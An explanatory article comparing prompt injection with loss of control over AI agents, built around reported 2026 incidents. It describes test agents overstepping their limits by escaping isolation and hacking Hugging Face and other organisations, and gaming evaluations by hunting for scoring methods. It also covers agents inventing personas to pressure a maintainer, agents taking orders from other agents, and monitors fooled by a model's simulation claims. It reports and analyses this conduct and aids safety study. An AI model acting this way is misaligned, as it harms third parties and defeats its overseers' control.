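| Whose aim the agent serves | An outsider's | One its operators did not intend, such as a good test score at any cost |
| Outside attacker | Always | None |
| Capability needed | Enough to read text and use a tool | Enough to get past security measures or human oversight |
| Evidence of harm by December 2026 | A few public cases with victims | Several break-ins, all during tests |
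| Limit on the harm | What the hijacked agents can reach | None that anyone can state in advance |
| Main remedies | Keeping strangers' text away from powerful tools, checks on actions | Training, isolation, monitoring, the ability to stop the model |

An agent can be hijacked even if it is weak and has no harmful goals. The bunq assistant could only answer questions, and it passed on a phishing message while trying to help. Breaking out of a secured environment takes a much more capable model. If newer models get better both at recognising planted instructions and at finding ways around barriers, the risk of hijacking could fall while the risk of escape rises.

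The possible harm also grows in different ways. A stranger who hijacks an agent usually gets the access its owner gave it, and can do more damage mainly by hijacking more agents. A model that escapes control may get access that nobody gave it.

### Why people called loss of control speculative

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the research by a large group of experts, concluded that AI systems at the start of 2026 lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control but were improving (AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts thought systems might end up outside anyone's control if they learned to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist shutdown (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). Specialists disagreed widely about how likely this was.

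There was already plenty of evidence that models cheat. About a decade earlier, a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting the same targets without finishing the race. Finding an unintended way to score well is called reward hacking. This behavior was harmless, though, and the more alarming examples came from situations that researchers had set up to provoke them.

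Before OpenAI's disclosure in July, Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* also distinguished between harmful acts that serve some other end and a stable goal of undermining human control, which a model would keep pursuing from one situation to the next. A model that resorts to blackmail or sabotage in a test may be doing so for some other end, and nobody had shown that a model could develop such a stable goal. The events of July did not show this either, but they showed that a model can do real damage without one.

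### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret answer. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and, in these tests, from each other.

On 8 July some of the agents reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and made this public on 21 July. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone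 had altered its public models or datasets.

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". Some of the tasks were probably impossible. 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to each other. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside the rules.

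Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their account of the motive differs slightly from OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking for the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to find out how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work.

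In either case, the aim was to pass a test. Many agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The agents' reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task, and a few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. The records were so long that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that it made mistakes and that they cannot rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately and found the same stolen credentials, so the broad account is well supported, but the exact shares are less certain.

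### Which safeguards were off

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to find out what the models could do without them. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company's system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

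In later experiments, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is more reassuring for OpenAI's customers than for everyone else, because the models that attacked Hugging Face's systems were not available to the public in that form, and no precaution by a ChatGPT user would have made a difference.

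### Similar cases at other companies

Anthropic has reported four incidents, covering seven test runs, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

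In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it blamed "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned exercise.

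These failures seem rare. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. But in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

Meta's case also began with a configuration mistake, this time by Irregular, a company that tests models for Meta. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that the mistake gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, while its moderator tried to remove them.

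### Ten runs out of 122

News articles often add that AI agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* explains what the figure measures.

AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test, though it says harm was sometimes narrowly avoided.

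The average of 8% conceals large differences between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurred in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The nine runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

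This was not an escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking filters. Its figure is therefore evidence of what these models may do in a hard hacking exercise with few restraints, but it doesn't measure how often a personal agent would do the same while sorting email.

### Did planted instructions cause these incidents?

Some coverage has blamed prompt injection for the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists indirect prompt injection first among the "primary vectors".

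The organisations that investigated the incidents give causes other than prompt injection. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and traces them to reward hacking, seemingly impossible tasks and agents' influence on one another. Anthropic blames its models' reasoning and the open internet connection, while Meta mentions the configuration mistake and the weakness that its model exploited. In AISI's account, the agent itself attempted prompt injection by trying to plant instructions for other people's AI tools. By contrast, a stranger probably set off the Cline compromise with planted text.

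Cross's claim can't be dismissed entirely, because at Hugging Face, agents took directions from messages that other agents had written. One agent hesitated because the attack would cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. The message came from neither its user nor its developer, so the episode resembles an indirect prompt injection. But no outsider was involved, and the agents were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages helped the attack spread but did not start it.

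### Whether the models went "rogue"

Many early headlines said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, and Newport collects examples in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* Several experts objected. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says the model did what it was asked to do, by cheating. Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* quotes another expert, Buckley, who compared the model to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park because someone left the gate open.

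The dog comparison is apt in that the models kept the goal they had been given. It is misleading because OpenAI had tried to close the gate, and because the models, unlike a dog, wrote that their target was off limits before going there. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour that goes far beyond what the developer intended, but not if it implies that the model has malicious goals of its own.

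Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, agrees with Buckley about what happened but finds his conclusion misleading. He argues that the classic thought experiment about dangerous AI also concerns a machine that pursues the objective people gave it in ways they never wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes much the same argument. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier avoids the word "rogue" and describes "genie behavior", in which models do what people ask in ways that people neither expect nor want.

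Most of this disagreement is about what "rogue" means. The models acted against their operators' intentions with no outsider steering them, which is what loss of control means here. That makes them rogue under one definition, but there is no evidence that they had the new and hostile goal that another definition requires. The loss of control was still limited. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses the word "rogue" but points out that the models never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore shut them down once it understood what was happening.

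### Where the two risks meet

Restricting an agent's access helps against both prompt injection and a model escaping control by itself. OpenAI concludes from the incident that least privilege and the separation of systems "remain as vital as ever". An agent can't use a tool it lacks, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or trying to get around an obstacle in its task.

A hijacked email assistant normally stays within the permissions it has, so narrow permissions may be enough protection. They are less reliable against a capable model that is trying to escape. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access. For the stronger models, OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, assuming that any one may fail.

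Planted text could also trigger behaviour a model is already prone to. If a model tends to break rules when it is stuck, an attacker could plant a message that appears to give it permission. The attacker would not need to supply the skill or persistence, because the model already has both. The hesitant agent at Hugging Face shows that a message can have this effect, although in that case the message came from another agent. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help whether they come from other agents or from strangers' emails.

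Conversely, a model pursuing its own task can use prompt injection against somebody else's agent, as AISI's test agent attempted. The victim would then suffer an ordinary prompt injection, with an escaped model as the attacker instead of a human.

### Where they part

A model that had no aims of its own and always tried to do what its user wanted would not break into another company to improve a test score. A stranger could still hijack it, though, by making his request look like the user's. In the inbox example, the assistant forwarded the document because it was trying to do its job. NHI Management Group, an industry body, calls alignment "a model property" and prompt injection "a system boundary problem". The two overlap somewhat, since training a model also makes it harder to hijack, but a model can't determine who wrote a message through better intentions alone.

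Outsiders can't inject instructions into an agent that never reads anything they wrote, but the agent may still cheat, delete files or look for a way around a restriction. CaMeL would give only limited protection against this, because its design treats the planner as trustworthy. If the planner chooses a harmful action, only the rules about what each tool may do could stop it.

Monitors also have to look for different things. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's insistent claim that it was in a simulation. A hijacked agent's reasoning may look innocent, since the agent treats the attacker's instructions as its user's. A monitor would have to compare the agent's action with what the user asked for.

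### Which risk should come first

Some people want to focus first on preventable harm that companies are causing now. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers talk of rogue machines a distraction. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". She adds that OpenAI benefits from attributing intent to its models, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

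Prompt injection fits this view well. It has already cost people money, an ordinary criminal can attempt it, and companies are connecting agents to millions of people's accounts. Most of the remedies are routine engineering that a company could start now. However, putting present harm first is no longer a reason to ignore loss of control, because the break-in at Hugging Face was also a present harm. The engineering that Khlaaf wants would have protected against it.

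Others think loss of control deserves more attention because its worst case is much worse. Bankr's users could get their money back and Cline could withdraw a bad release, but if people could no longer stop a powerful AI system, they might have no way to recover. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

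The argument rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its cost. Suppose that losing control of an AI system would cost $10 trillion. With a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion a year,

far more than the known losses from prompt injection. With a probability of 1 in 10 million, it is only $1 million a year. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions. The July incident is a reason to raise the estimate, because models did something that many experts had thought was beyond them. It says less about the final step, from cheating on a test to lasting independence from human control.

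The best use of the next hour of work depends on what an organization can control as well as on expected loss. A business installing an email assistant can do almost nothing about how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but it can decide what the assistant may read and send. The laboratories have to deal with both risks. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run of one kind of training was still on hold.

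A law aimed at one of these risks may do nothing about the other. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems, which could matter a great deal if a model escaped control. It would not help the woman whose assistant forwarded a document to a stranger, because the developer would have seen only an agent sending an email, as millions of others do every day.
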